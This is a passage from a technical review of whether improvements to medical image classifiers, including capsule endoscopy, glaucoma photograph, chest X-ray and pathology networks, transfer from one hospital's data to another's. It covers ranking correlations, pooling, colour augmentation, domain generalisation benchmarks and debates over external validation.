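ConvNeXt-Base came first on CV2024, which has images from Delhi, but seventh on Kvasir-Capsule and ninth on Galar, which has images from Germany. A developer who chose by CV2024 would therefore have picked one of the three weakest networks for Galar. Swin-B came first on both Kvasir-Capsule and Galar but fifth on CV2024, so a developer who chose by Kvasir-Capsule would have picked the best network for Galar but a middling one for CV2024.

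Hanson and Jha conclude that how useful an internal ranking is depends on the target dataset, and they warn against reading much into single correlations from 11 networks. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.46 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.191 and 0.17 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.700. These intervals are too wide to establish that Kvasir-Capsule predicts Galar better than it predicts CV2024. A single network can also change a correlation substantially. ConvNeXt-Base supplies 64 of the 162 in the sum of *d*² for CV2024 and Galar, and leaving it out would raise that correlation from 0.264 to at least 0.45. Even the rankings from two halves of one hospital's dataset agree only moderately.

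Hanson and Jha repeated the comparison between Delhi and Galar with 11 versions of CAFormer and Swin trained on CV2024 data, including the flips-and-rotations pair. The rank correlation between macro F1 on the two datasets was −0.209. But eight of the 11 versions scored between 0.287 and 0.297 on Galar, a range about as wide as the standard deviation between training runs, so noise could have produced much of the Galar ranking.

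The answer also depends on the score. For the same 11 classifiers, the rank correlation between Delhi and Galar, calculated from their published figures, is −0.64 for MCC and +0.65 for mean AUC. Most of this comes from a difference between two groups. Six classifiers were trained in stages with class-balanced sampling, while the other five trained the whole network from the start with ordinary sampling. In Delhi, the six mostly did better than the five on both measures. On Galar, all six had a higher AUC but a lower MCC than any of the five. The six therefore kept their advantage in ordering the frames, which AUC measures, but did worse on final answers, which MCC measures. The five are all CAFormers and four of the six are Swins, so the choice of network may account for part of the difference.

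### Other medical rankings

In some recent medical comparisons, the candidate models had nearly the same internal scores. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), internal accuracies ranged only from 94.5% to 95.6%, and leakage had inflated them. On external images, after the researchers removed duplicates of training images, accuracies differed by up to 17 percentage points. The network with the best score on the tuning images did worst on the external ones.

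A competition gives a clearer reversal. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) reports how teams' classifiers for eye scans performed on patients from Brest, in France, and from Algeria. The team MIPLAB won at Brest with a score of 0.491, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.453, but came fifth in Algeria with 0.324, where FERLIV won with 0.413. The two teams' 95% intervals in Algeria do not overlap. Teams' ranks changed by an average of 3.2 places between the two groups, but many of those changes could be due to chance, because the teams in the middle of the Brest table had scores too close to separate and the Algerian group was small.

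Rankings agree better when the two datasets are alike. *CRS-Bench* (2026) compares 15 pretrained networks. Their rankings by AUC on Stanford's CheXpert X-rays and Boston's MIMIC-CXR X-rays had a rank correlation of 0.864. The benchmark also combines several measures of reliability into one score. When that score was calculated without one dataset, its rank correlation with the networks' order on the omitted dataset was 0.709 for eye photographs, 0.550 for skin images and 0.271 for CheXpert. The network with the highest score never ranked first on the omitted dataset.

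Changing only the labels can change how models rank. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares rankings of X-ray networks under labels from different sources. The rankings had a correlation of about 0.96 for fluid around the lungs, the finding on which the sources agreed most, but were less stable for findings on which the sources disagreed.

### Does the gain itself carry over?

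These comparisons rank whole classifiers. A developer considering a training change wants to know whether it will make the same difference on another dataset. Yang and colleagues tested this by training networks on Kvasir-Capsule with and without their blood and light maps, then running both versions on 15,298 Galar frames. The table gives the change in mean AUC.

| Network | Gain on Kvasir-Capsule | Runs with a gain | Gain on Galar | Runs with a gain |
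|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | +0.023 | 5 of 6 | +0.002 | 4 of 6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, trained afresh | +0.014 | 6 of 10 | −0.001 | 5 of 10 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | +0.018 | 4 of 6 | +0.011 | 4 of 6 |
| ResNet-18 | −0.017 | 2 of 6 | −0.010 | 2 of 6 |

The direction of the change on Kvasir-Capsule roughly predicted the direction on Galar, but the size of the change did not predict the size on Galar. For EfficientNet-B0, the network in the paper's headline result, the average gain on Galar was close to zero. Its six runs changed the Galar AUC by +0.036, +0.034, +0.039, +0.002, −0.053 and −0.047. The 95% interval for the average is about −0.04 to +0.05, so the results are equally consistent with the whole gain carrying over and with a loss of the same size. With that much variation, the team would need nearly 30 pairs of runs to have a good chance of detecting a true gain of 0.023.

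Yang and colleagues summarise transfer as a retention ratio, the gain on Galar divided by the gain on Kvasir-Capsule. The ratio is nearly the same for ConvNeXt-Tiny (0.60) and ResNet-18 (0.59), although the maps helped one network on both datasets and harmed the other on both. It is also unstable when the gain on Kvasir-Capsule is small. Reporting the two gains side by side is more informative.

The gain on Kvasir-Capsule is also a poor basis for expecting better results in Germany. The largest consistent improvement was for lymphangiectasia, where EfficientNet-B0's AUC rose from 0.238 to 0.337. Averaged over the 11 classes, that rise accounts for 0.009 of the total gain of 0.023. An AUC of 0.238 means that the network ranked a frame without the condition above a frame with it about three times in four. An AUC of 0.337 is still worse than guessing, so the maps only made the network less wrong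 on this class, for the patients in seven test videos.

The choice of network mattered much more than the maps. Without the maps, EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.760 on Kvasir-Capsule and ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 0.746, a difference within the noise. On Galar, EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.636 and ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 0.735.

### How far scores usually fall

A training change keeps its gain only if it leaves the fall between hospitals about the same:

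external gain = internal gain − (fall with the change − fall without it)

Without the maps, EfficientNet-B0's AUC fell by 0.124 from Kvasir-Capsule to Galar. With them, it fell by 0.145. The extra 0.021 drop offset nearly all of the 0.023 gain from the maps on Kvasir-Capsule.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on external data than on internal data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives the cut-off for a substantial fall as 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The studies were too varied to pool, and their external test sets were usually smaller than their internal ones. Another review, *Radiology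 artificial intelligence*, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall.

*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), a preprint covering 100 studies, reports a median fall in AUC of 0.09, with changes ranging from a rise of 0.05 to a fall of 0.21. The researchers tried to predict each study's fall from 13 reported details, including the internal AUC, the number of training images and the type of network. Their predictions were worse than assuming the average fall every time. This fits the other evidence, but the review deserves little weight on its own. Its search of ten years of medical imaging research returned exactly 100 records and the researchers excluded none, which is hard to believe.

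The drop in AUC also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. In Rafferty and Rajan's tests, networks trained on Spain's PadChest X-rays lost 0.2 to 0.3 in AUC on the Stanford and Boston collections, while networks trained on Stanford's X-rays transferred best to PadChest.

The typical fall from one dataset to another, 0.06 to 0.09, is several times the gain from most training changes. A small difference in that fall between two versions of a classifier can therefore reverse a gain of 0.01 or 0.02.

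### What the two sides disagree about

The two groups' measurements are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of models, from methods that barely work to excellent networks, and a network that is far better on one set of images is nearly always better on a similar one. Teney and colleagues looked at small differences among models that were already good, and most training changes produce differences of that size. Suppose external accuracy follows internal accuracy exactly, apart from a random error for each model with a standard deviation of one point. Two models ten points apart on the internal test will almost never swap places on the external one. Two models one point apart, the median lead in the MICCAI papers, will swap about a quarter of the time. A strong correlation across all models therefore doesn't reliably show which of two similar models will do better on another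 dataset, even when neither relies on a shortcut.

Researchers disagree about how often a feature that is useful on one dataset becomes misleading on another, and so about what developers should do. Teney and colleagues object to the advice, which they quote from Miller and colleagues, that "we can focus on a single metric". The advice saves a great deal of work if harmful changes are rare, but if they are common between hospitals, it leads developers to keep training past the point where the classifier is best for other hospitals' patients. The medical results favour Teney and colleagues' caution, but most of them come from one or two pairs of datasets, and researchers are more likely to publish a surprising reversal than a ranking that held.

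Reliably distinguishing a rank correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.7 would take about 40 networks for each pair of datasets, not 11. The number of hospitals matters even more, because testing 3,000 models on one pair of datasets still gives results for only that pair. Researchers would also need to train every network several times with the change and several times without it, then compare the internal gain with the gain at each hospital. Hanson and Jha used many networks but did not test one change across them, while Yang and colleagues tested a single change with three networks and one external dataset. If the gains rose together across most pairs of hospitals, developers could rely on the internal test to choose training changes. If they did so only between hospitals with similar equipment, patients and labels, developers would need to know how similar a new hospital was before trusting an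 internal gain.

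## Can a change in training make gains carry over?

Developers can try to make a classifier's gains carry over to a new hospital by randomly distorting the training images, giving all images a common appearance, pooling images from more hospitals, or starting from a larger pretrained network. Each of these methods has raised scores on external test sets in some studies but not in others. Sceptics say much of the improvement disappears when researchers tune ordinary training just as carefully.

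### Three collections of eye photographs

Rahman and colleagues, whose networks all failed on the G1020 eye photographs, also tried distortion, normalisation and pooling on three other collections. ACRIMA has 705 photographs (56% showing glaucoma), ORIGA has 650 (26%) and RIM-ONE DL has 485 (35%). They used five networks pretrained on everyday photographs, from the small MobileNetV2 to the much larger ResNet50. They trained each network on 70% of one collection, tuned it on 15% and kept the last 15% for the internal test. The external test used every image in the other two collections. Five networks, three training collections and three seeds made 45 trained networks.

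The mean AUC was 0.913 on the internal tests and 0.702 on the external ones. The table gives the averages over all five networks.

| Trained on | ACRIMA | ORIGA | RIM-ONE DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.998 | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| ORIGA | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.758 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.635 | 0.716 | 0.932 |

All five networks lost between 0.179 and 0.238 in AUC, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The training collection mattered more than the network. Networks trained on ORIGA had the lowest internal AUC and the highest external AUC. The true average fall may be smaller than 0.211. None of the collections has patient identifiers, so one eye of a patient may be in the training set and the other in the internal test, which would inflate the internal AUC. Without the networks trained on ACRIMA, whose near-perfect internal AUC is the most suspicious, the average fall was 0.157.

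### Two ways to deal with colour

ACRIMA's photographs are a strong orange-red, ORIGA's are yellow-brown and RIM-ONE DL's are darker and redder. Rahman and colleagues tried to remove these color differences with a version of the LAB formula that Imtiaz and Iakovidis applied to polyp images.

The program shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and treats a pixel as retina if its red, green or blue value is above 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. It converts the photograph to the LAB color space and calculates the average and spread of each of the three channels over the retina pixels. It averages these figures over all the source dataset's training images to get six reference numbers. It then shifts and stretches each channel of every image, in training and in testing, so that the channel's average and spread match the reference.

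Strong colour augmentation varies the colours of the training images so that no single shade is a reliable clue, and leaves the test images unchanged. The ordinary training in this study already changed brightness and contrast at random by up to 20%. The stronger version multiplies brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, and shifts the hue by up to a tenth of the colour wheel in either direction. The program draws new values each time it uses an image, so the same optic disc may be pale orange in one epoch and dark pink in the next.

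The researchers trained 225 more networks to compare these two methods with three others. Grey-world balancing scales the red, green and blue channels until their averages are equal. CLAHE increases contrast separately in small tiles of the image, and the Ben Graham method subtracts a blurred copy of the image to even out the lighting.

| Training change | Internal AUC | External AUC | External sensitivity | External specificity |
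|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.702 | 0.726 | 0.506 |
| Grey-world | 0.920 | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.507 |
| CLAHE | 0.915 | 0.712 | 0.689 | 0.559 |
| Ben Graham | 0.910 | 0.733 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| LAB reference | 0.910 | 0.755 | 0.653 | 0.674 |
| Strong colour augmentation | 0.912 | 0.754 | 0.607 | 0.729 |

LAB normalisation raised the external AUC by 0.053 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.060) and strong colour augmentation raised it by 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071). Each recovered about a quarter of the fall. A developer who relied on the internal test would have missed these gains and chosen grey-world balancing, the only method that lowered the external AUC, although its differences from no change are within the noise. The conflict between the tests is clearer for EfficientNet-B0, where strong colour augmentation lowered the internal AUC from 0.924 to 0.906 and raised the external AUC from 0.739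 to 0.795.

The two best methods each raised the AUC in 27 of the 30 combinations of network, training collection and external collection, but the gains were uneven. LAB normalisation raised it by an average of 0.110 on test images from ACRIMA, 0.033 on those from RIM-ONE DL and only 0.016 on those from ORIGA. For networks trained on RIM-ONE DL and tested on ACRIMA, the AUC rose from 0.635 to 0.795. The larger gain on ACRIMA fits a colour explanation, because ACRIMA has the most saturated images, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test that directly.

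Both methods also made the networks less likely to classify an eye as diseased. In a screening programme of 1,000 people, 35 of them with glaucoma, the sensitivities and specificities in the table would give about 477 false alarms and 10 missed cases without either method, 315 and 12 with LAB normalisation, and 262 and 14 with strong colour augmentation. A clinic that cares mainly about missed cases could reasonably consider either method worse at these thresholds, even though both improved the ranking of the images.

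### Resetting the threshold

A hospital can also keep the network and choose a new threshold. Rahman and colleagues labelled 10% of the external images, between 48 and 70 photographs, as a calibration sample and picked the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on that sample. On the remaining 90%, specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670 and sensitivity fell from 0.726 to 0.609. Balanced accuracy went from 0.616 to 0.639, and the 95% interval for that change includes zero. With a calibration sample three times as large, balanced accuracy reached only 0.645.

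The original thresholds were partly arbitrary because 13 of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA separated their tuning images perfectly, so many thresholds did equally well on those images. Recalibration corrects a badly chosen threshold, but a network with an AUC of 0.70 separates the classes only weakly, whatever threshold is used.

### More hospitals in the training set

A network trained on pooled data from several cameras and several kinds of patient should depend less on any one of them. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study, the pooled network had the highest AUC in Indiana. Capsule networks also improved when their training frames came from more videos.

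Rahman and colleagues trained networks on two of their collections together and tested them on the third. They decided beforehand to count pooling as an improvement only if it raised the AUC by at least 0.02 and the 95% interval excluded zero. Pooling didn't meet that standard, with an external AUC of 0.695 against an average of 0.702 for the two networks trained on one collection each. It did 0.034 better than the network trained on the worse collection and 0.048 worse than the one trained on the better collection. Pooling therefore helps a developer who would otherwise have picked the worse collection, and nobody can tell which is better without labelled images from the new hospital. When they cut the pool to the size of a single collection, the AUC was 0.712, so a shortage of images doesn't explain the result.

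Pooling lowered the AUC from 0.709 to 0.671 when the test images came from RIM-ONE DL, but changed it by less than 0.01 when they came from ACRIMA or ORIGA. The pool for the RIM-ONE DL test consisted of ACRIMA and ORIGA, the two collections whose shares of glaucoma differ most. The formula for a classifier that knows only the hospital, applied to the collections, gives an AUC of 0.66 in that pool, compared with 0.60 and 0.56 in the other two. A hospital shortcut would produce this pattern, but three pools are too few to establish that one caused it.

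In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. They used nine labels and four chest X-ray collections, from the NIH, Stanford, Boston and Spain. For each label, they trained one DenseNet-121 on images from one hospital and another on those images plus images from a second hospital, then tested both models on held-out images from the two hospitals. This test should favour pooling, since the pooled model has trained on images from both hospitals.

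Compton and colleagues scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images (diseased and healthy at each hospital). Adding the second hospital's images to the training set lowered this score in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. When they kept the number of training images the same, the score fell in 51%.

They attribute the harm to the hospital shortcut, which pooling can create when a disease is more common at one hospital than at the other. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the Boston images and 1.3% of the NIH ones. In 37 of the 47 settings where pooling did harm, accuracy rose for the patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly, such as Boston patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, and fell for the rest. Pooling tended to do the most harm when the added hospital had less disease than the original one. It often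 hurt accuracy on pneumonia but hardly ever on an enlarged heart, perhaps because an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network has less reason to rely on the hospital.

Worst-group accuracy depends on a network's final answers, not on how it ranks the images. Adding many healthy images makes a network less likely to call any X-ray diseased, so some of the falls in accuracy may come from unsuitable thresholds rather than a shortcut. The scores were also very low, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia.

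### Why balancing helps only sometimes

One remedy is to make the disease equally common at every hospital in the pool, which Compton and colleagues did by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease. In the 47 settings where plain pooling had hurt, balancing did better than plain pooling in 45, but it beat training on the single original hospital in only 33. In the 61 settings where plain pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26.

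Balanced pooling sometimes does worse than training on a single hospital, partly because balancing shrinks the training set. To raise the NIH's pneumonia prevalence to Boston's, a developer has to throw away about four-fifths of the NIH images. When the researchers held the size of the training set constant, balanced pooling did worse than a single hospital in 16% of settings, compared with 27% when they didn't.

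The other reason would apply even with unlimited data. Suppose a patch of lung has a brightness of 110 in healthy patients and 120 in diseased ones at hospital A, and 100 and 110 at hospital B. Half the patients at each hospital are diseased, so knowing the hospital alone doesn't help predict disease. But a brightness of 110 means healthy at A and diseased at B. A network that can recognise the hospital can classify both groups correctly, while one that can't will misclassify either A's healthy patients or B's diseased ones. A network trained only at A would classify A's patients perfectly. Compton and colleagues draw on earlier theory to make this point, and one of their results fits it. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital could be identified from the atelectasis networks' features with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for other findings.

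A developer might then add data only from hospitals that resemble the one where the classifier will be used. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested this by predicting deaths among intensive-care patients at 12 American hospitals. Adding one particular hospital's records raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01. They measured how alike two hospitals were by training a simple classifier to tell their records apart, which is harder when the hospitals are similar. At one hospital, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding records from the three most different ones lowered it to 0.826. The measure is a rough guide, since its correlation with the loss of AUC between hospitals was only about 0.3. It may be less useful for X-rays, where networks can tell almost any two hospitals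 apart.

### Distorting images much more

The best external results come from augmentation far stronger than usual. In *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find prostate cancer in microscope slides. Their method, StrongAugment, changes each image in two to five random ways, in sequence. The possible changes include blurring, rotation, and making the image almost black or nearly twice as bright. They set the ranges as wide as they could before training any networks, so they couldn't have fitted the ranges to a particular test set.

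The researchers compared StrongAugment with three common automatic augmentation methods, training five networks with each method on slides from 30 Helsinki patients. All four methods did about equally well on a Dutch test set. They then altered the same Dutch images, keeping the patients and labels fixed. When they doubled the brightness, the AUC was 0.461 higher with StrongAugment than with TrivialAugment, one of the three other methods. The ordinary external tests had mostly not revealed this weakness. Networks trained with RandAugment, another of the three, did about as well as those trained with StrongAugment on four external datasets but scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a fifth, from Vancouver.

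In a further test, the team cut tissue from three new patients into 36 sections, had four Finnish hospital laboratories stain them on three kinds of glass, and scanned each on two machines. StrongAugment's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than RandAugment's on 24 of the 72 images. Across comparisons with all three competing methods, it was at least 0.03 lower on only one image. These differences come almost entirely from the laboratory and the scanner, so the test gives good evidence about equipment but very little about new kinds of patient. Pohjonen and colleagues say that augmentation doesn't solve the problem alone, and their networks still did worse when the training labels contained more errors.

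*MorphGen* (2025), also on tissue slides, reports similar results. Networks trained at one medical centre and tested elsewhere averaged 62.4 with ordinary training, 73.3 with stain normalisation (a standard method that matches the slides' stain colours) and 85.5 with augmentation. Augmentation raised the average for every training centre. Stain normalisation raised it by 32 points for one centre and lowered it slightly, within the noise, for another.

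The result may not extend to every organ. On capsule images, all three colour distortions that Hanson and Jha tried lowered the macro F1 in Delhi. Stain colour on a slide varies mostly with the laboratory, whereas redness in the bowel is one of the signs that a capsule classifier has to find.

### Algorithms designed for unseen hospitals

Domain generalisation algorithms have also been developed to train models for sources not seen in training. Ordinary training pools the images and minimises the average loss. Invariant risk minimisation, a well-known alternative, looks for features for which the same final layer works best at every training hospital. A hospital mark would not qualify, because its relationship to disease varies between hospitals.

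Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested algorithms meant to help a classifier work on unfamiliar kinds of images, using seven image collections and identical conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of these algorithms. They also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its trained versions. A developer who tunes an algorithm's settings on images from the "unseen" hospital is using information that would not be available in practice.

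Papers from 2026 still repeat the finding, including *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) and, for programs that outline organs and lesions, *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026). In pathology, *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared 28 algorithms in 1,260 runs, leaving each source of slides out of training in turn. Ordinary training with random changes to the stain colours (stain augmentation) came first, closely followed by two of the specialised algorithms, and the survey concludes that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution". *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (2024) compared 30 algorithms on three tasks in 7,560 runs. Stain augmentation was again consistently among the best methods, as was pretraining on unlabelled slides.

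Papers that introduce new algorithms report larger gains. *PhaseAT* (2026) trains networks on images altered to make the networks as likely as possible to err. It alters the phase, the part of an image's wave pattern that fixes where edges lie. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, it averaged 85.7% over held-out hospitals, against 77.9% for ordinary training and about 81% to 82% for other recent algorithms. On photographs of diabetic eye disease, it scored 58.1% against 51.8%. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) also reports that invariant risk minimisation and a related algorithm clearly beat ordinary training on diabetic eye disease.

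These results are hard to reconcile with the benchmarks unless the studies put different amounts of effort into tuning the baseline. A team developing a new algorithm has more reason to tune it well than to tune the method it hopes to beat. The independent benchmarks therefore deserve more weight, though they test algorithms with a fixed budget that may favor simple methods.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) considers hospitals that would label the same image differently, as when one calls any break wider than 3 mm an ulcer and another requires 5 mm. A network trained on their pooled data can only compromise between the two definitions. The paper proves that a classifier given each image's source can do strictly better, but anyone using it at a new hospital has to know which definition that hospital follows.

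### Larger pretrained medical models

RETFound is a network pretrained on 904,170 unlabelled eye photographs by learning to fill in hidden parts of each image. These photographs cover far more cameras and patients than any labelled dataset, so one might expect the network to transfer well.

Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) tested this in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*. They adapted RETFound and three networks pretrained on everyday photographs to recognise nine eye conditions in 4,370 images from Faridpur, Bangladesh, then tested them unchanged on collections from elsewhere. The first two score columns after the internal test show accuracy, and the last shows balanced accuracy in telling eyes with glaucoma from healthy ones.

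| Classifier | Internal | RFMiD | JSIEC | REFUGE (glaucoma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary networks, averaged | 0.909 | 0.684 | 0.815 | 0.606 |
| RETFound alone | 0.893 | 0.587 | 0.723 | 0.534 |
| RETFound added to the three | 0.915 | 0.676 | 0.785 | 0.577 |
| Optic-disc network added to the three | 0.910 | 0.809 | 0.838 | 0.681 |

Adding RETFound gave the best internal score of any system but lowered all three external scores. The internal gain amounts to about four of the 656 test images. On REFUGE, RETFound ranked the eyes about as well as the three ordinary networks did (AUC 0.816 against 0.807), but it classified 92% of healthy eyes as glaucoma, so much of its failure there came from the decision threshold. Sourav and colleagues trained it only once, with its published default settings, and more careful tuning might narrow the gap.

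The last row of the table supports the view that a change in training can make gains carry over. The added network receives only a crop around the optic disc, with the disc, cup and blood vessels marked, and helps to decide between glaucoma, myopia and healthy. It left the internal accuracy almost unchanged and raised the glaucoma AUC on REFUGE from 0.807 to 0.885. Balanced accuracy on REFUGE rose with all three seeds, and on ORIGA it rose by 0.021. When Sourav and colleagues retrained the added network on whole photographs, only 8% of the REFUGE gain remained, so the focus on the disc caused most of it. The RFMiD gain is less certain, because it averaged 0.049 over three seeds, not the 0.125 in the table, and one seed produced a loss. Specificity on REFUGE was still only 0.411, compared with 0.927 on the internal test.

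Other results for pretrained medical models are mixed. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that pretraining on retinal images beat pretraining on everyday photographs for grading diabetic eye disease but made no measurable difference on its other tasks. *FunduSegmenter* (2025), which adapts RETFound to outline the optic disc and cup, reports better overall results than competing methods on external images. Outlining a visible structure may transfer more easily than diagnosing disease, because hospitals are less likely to disagree about where the disc ends.

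Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, trained six large pretrained models and two ordinary networks on adult chest X-rays and tested them on children's X-rays. The mean AUC was about 0.92 on adults and 0.78 on children, and every model lost more than 0.10. Training more of a network's layers on the adult X-rays improved results on children on average, though not for every model. The labeling also differed, since three radiologists read each adult training image and one read each child's.

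More pretraining data seems to help somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation of 20 pathology models in which those pretrained on more data tended to be less sensitive to which medical centre a slide came from (correlation 0.69). But none was fully robust, and correcting both the slides' colours and the models' features did not remove the losses between centres.

### A recipe retrained on another organ

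All these tests apply a trained classifier to new data. In *MAGE*, Jun, Woo and colleagues (2026) also applied their training method to new data. They wanted to tell stomach cancer from adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, and were concerned that networks were relying on bleeding and lighting. During training, one network is given only the growth, in grey, with everything outside a doctor's outline blacked out. A second network is given the full colour image and learns to match the doctors' labels, the first network's scores and the places where the first network responds most strongly. Only the second network is needed after training, so doctors don't have to outline growths in new images.

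On stomach images from Seoul, the recipe had an average AUC of 0.786 over 20 runs, against 0.750 for the best competitor. Jun and colleagues then retrained it and its competitors on PICCOLO, a collection of colon images from 40 patients. They trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the remaining third, rotating the thirds. MAGE had the highest AUC, 0.943 against 0.929 for a Swin-Tiny network pretrained on everyday photographs, but Swin-Tiny had the higher macro F1, 0.853 against 0.817.

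The recipe's advantage therefore carried over to another organ in ranking images, but not in classifying them at a threshold of 0.5, where it missed more of the diseased images. A different threshold might have changed which method did better. With only 40 patients, a lead of 0.014 in AUC could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show how a network trained in Seoul would do on colon images, because every network in it was trained on PICCOLO.

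### Which remedy for which cause

The disagreement is partly about different causes, because each remedy works on only some of the five explanations.

| Explanation | Training changes and other remedies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital shortcut | Balanced pooling; edited images that break the link | Balancing discards data and can leave the hospital's influence in place |
| Equipment | Colour normalisation; strong augmentation | Can remove colour that is a sign of disease |
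| Class balance | Correcting scores; a new threshold | Neither improves the ranking |
| Patients and labels | Images of the new kind of patient; shared definitions | Needs local, carefully labelled images |
| Chance, leakage, selection | More runs; clean splits; a fresh test set | Shows whether a gain is real but doesn't create one |

Training on edited images is the most direct way to reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut, but it can create a new one. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray, so that networks can be trained on, for example, a mass without the other findings that usually accompany it. Training on these images largely removed the networks' reliance on the accompanying findings. But the program added only one finding at a time, and the networks then tended to miss a second finding when one was already present.

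Colour methods can't help when the labels differ, which may be why nothing Rahman and colleagues tried made a difference on G1020. These methods are also of little use against a hospital mark that doesn't involve colour, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train each recipe on every one of perhaps ten hospitals' datasets, with several seeds, and test it at the other nine. They would need to give ordinary training the same augmentation options and tuning effort as the other recipes, tune only on source images, and fix the thresholds before the external tests. Rahman and colleagues' design comes closest, but it has only three main datasets, so each one appears in four of the six pairs of training and test collections. If the optimists are right, the gains from a method such as strong augmentation would be positive at nearly every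 hospital and would remain when compared with the better-tuned baseline. The sceptics would expect most of the gain to vanish, or its sign to depend on the pair of hospitals. If researchers also recorded each hospital's equipment, prevalence and labelling rules, they could check whether developers could predict the sign before training.

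## What evidence supports the claim that a training change generalises?

When a training change raises a classifier's internal score, the developer often tests the new classifier at one other hospital and, if the score rises there too, reports that the change generalises. Researchers disagree about how much such a test can show.

Some researchers treat external testing as the standard. In a review of machine learning in health informatics, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) argue for external tests and robustness checks because these better estimate how a model will perform in varied real settings. According to Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, some journals require any paper that introduces a model to include an external test. This rule makes sense because internal tests did not reveal the hospital shortcuts in the pneumonia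 and COVID-19 networks, and most of the radiology algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed did worse on external images.

Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless question the journals' rule, because a team that needs one external result has a reason to report the result from the hospital where its model did well.

### The case against a single external test

Van Calster and colleagues want more external tests, but they deny that passing one makes a model "validated", because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. Their examples are mostly formulas that calculate a patient's risk from a few facts, but the argument also covers image classifiers.

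EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, shows that a model's risk estimates can become less accurate over time. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a test in 2001 that measured only the AUC would not have revealed the problem.

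Van Calster and colleagues also criticise the usual rules for declaring success. Under one, a model passes if the 95% confidence interval of its external AUC includes the AUC its developers first reported. Small tests make this easier to pass, because fewer patients mean a wider interval. They cite a rule of thumb that an external test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in its smaller class. The Indiana test of the pneumonia networks had 39, and the Delhi capsule test had 17 frames of erythema.

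*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposed that each hospital run its own tests instead. The hospital would first test the model on its stored records. It would then run the model in silent mode, in which doctors don't see the model's answers but staff record them and compare them with the eventual diagnoses. The developers would adjust the model using those records, and the hospital would repeat the test for as long as it used the model.

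They argue that researchers usually choose external datasets because the data are available, not because they resemble data from the hospitals that will use the model. Some models also depend on how a hospital works. If a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would ask how that was possible, since the three places treat patients and record data so differently. A model helps patients only if doctors act on its predictions, and a test on another hospital's stored data can't measure whether they do.

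### What each side can reply

Supporters of external testing can argue that many hospitals are too small to test a classifier well. If 1% of images show the disease, a hospital needs about 10,000 labelled images to collect 100 diseased ones. Local tests also come too late for the developer, who has to choose between training changes before any hospital receives the product.

A local test can also miss the same shortcuts as an internal test. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays from several sites, with an AUC of 0.78 on held-out patients. The AUC dropped to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the doctor's request. Much of the network's success therefore came from facts that the doctor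 already had. A hospital could repeat the ordinary test every year and keep finding an AUC of 0.78 without detecting this problem.

Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to measure whether a model is useful as well as whether it is accurate. The silent run of Google's mammography classifier in London supports their view, because it exposed an unsuitable threshold that the test on stored images had not revealed.

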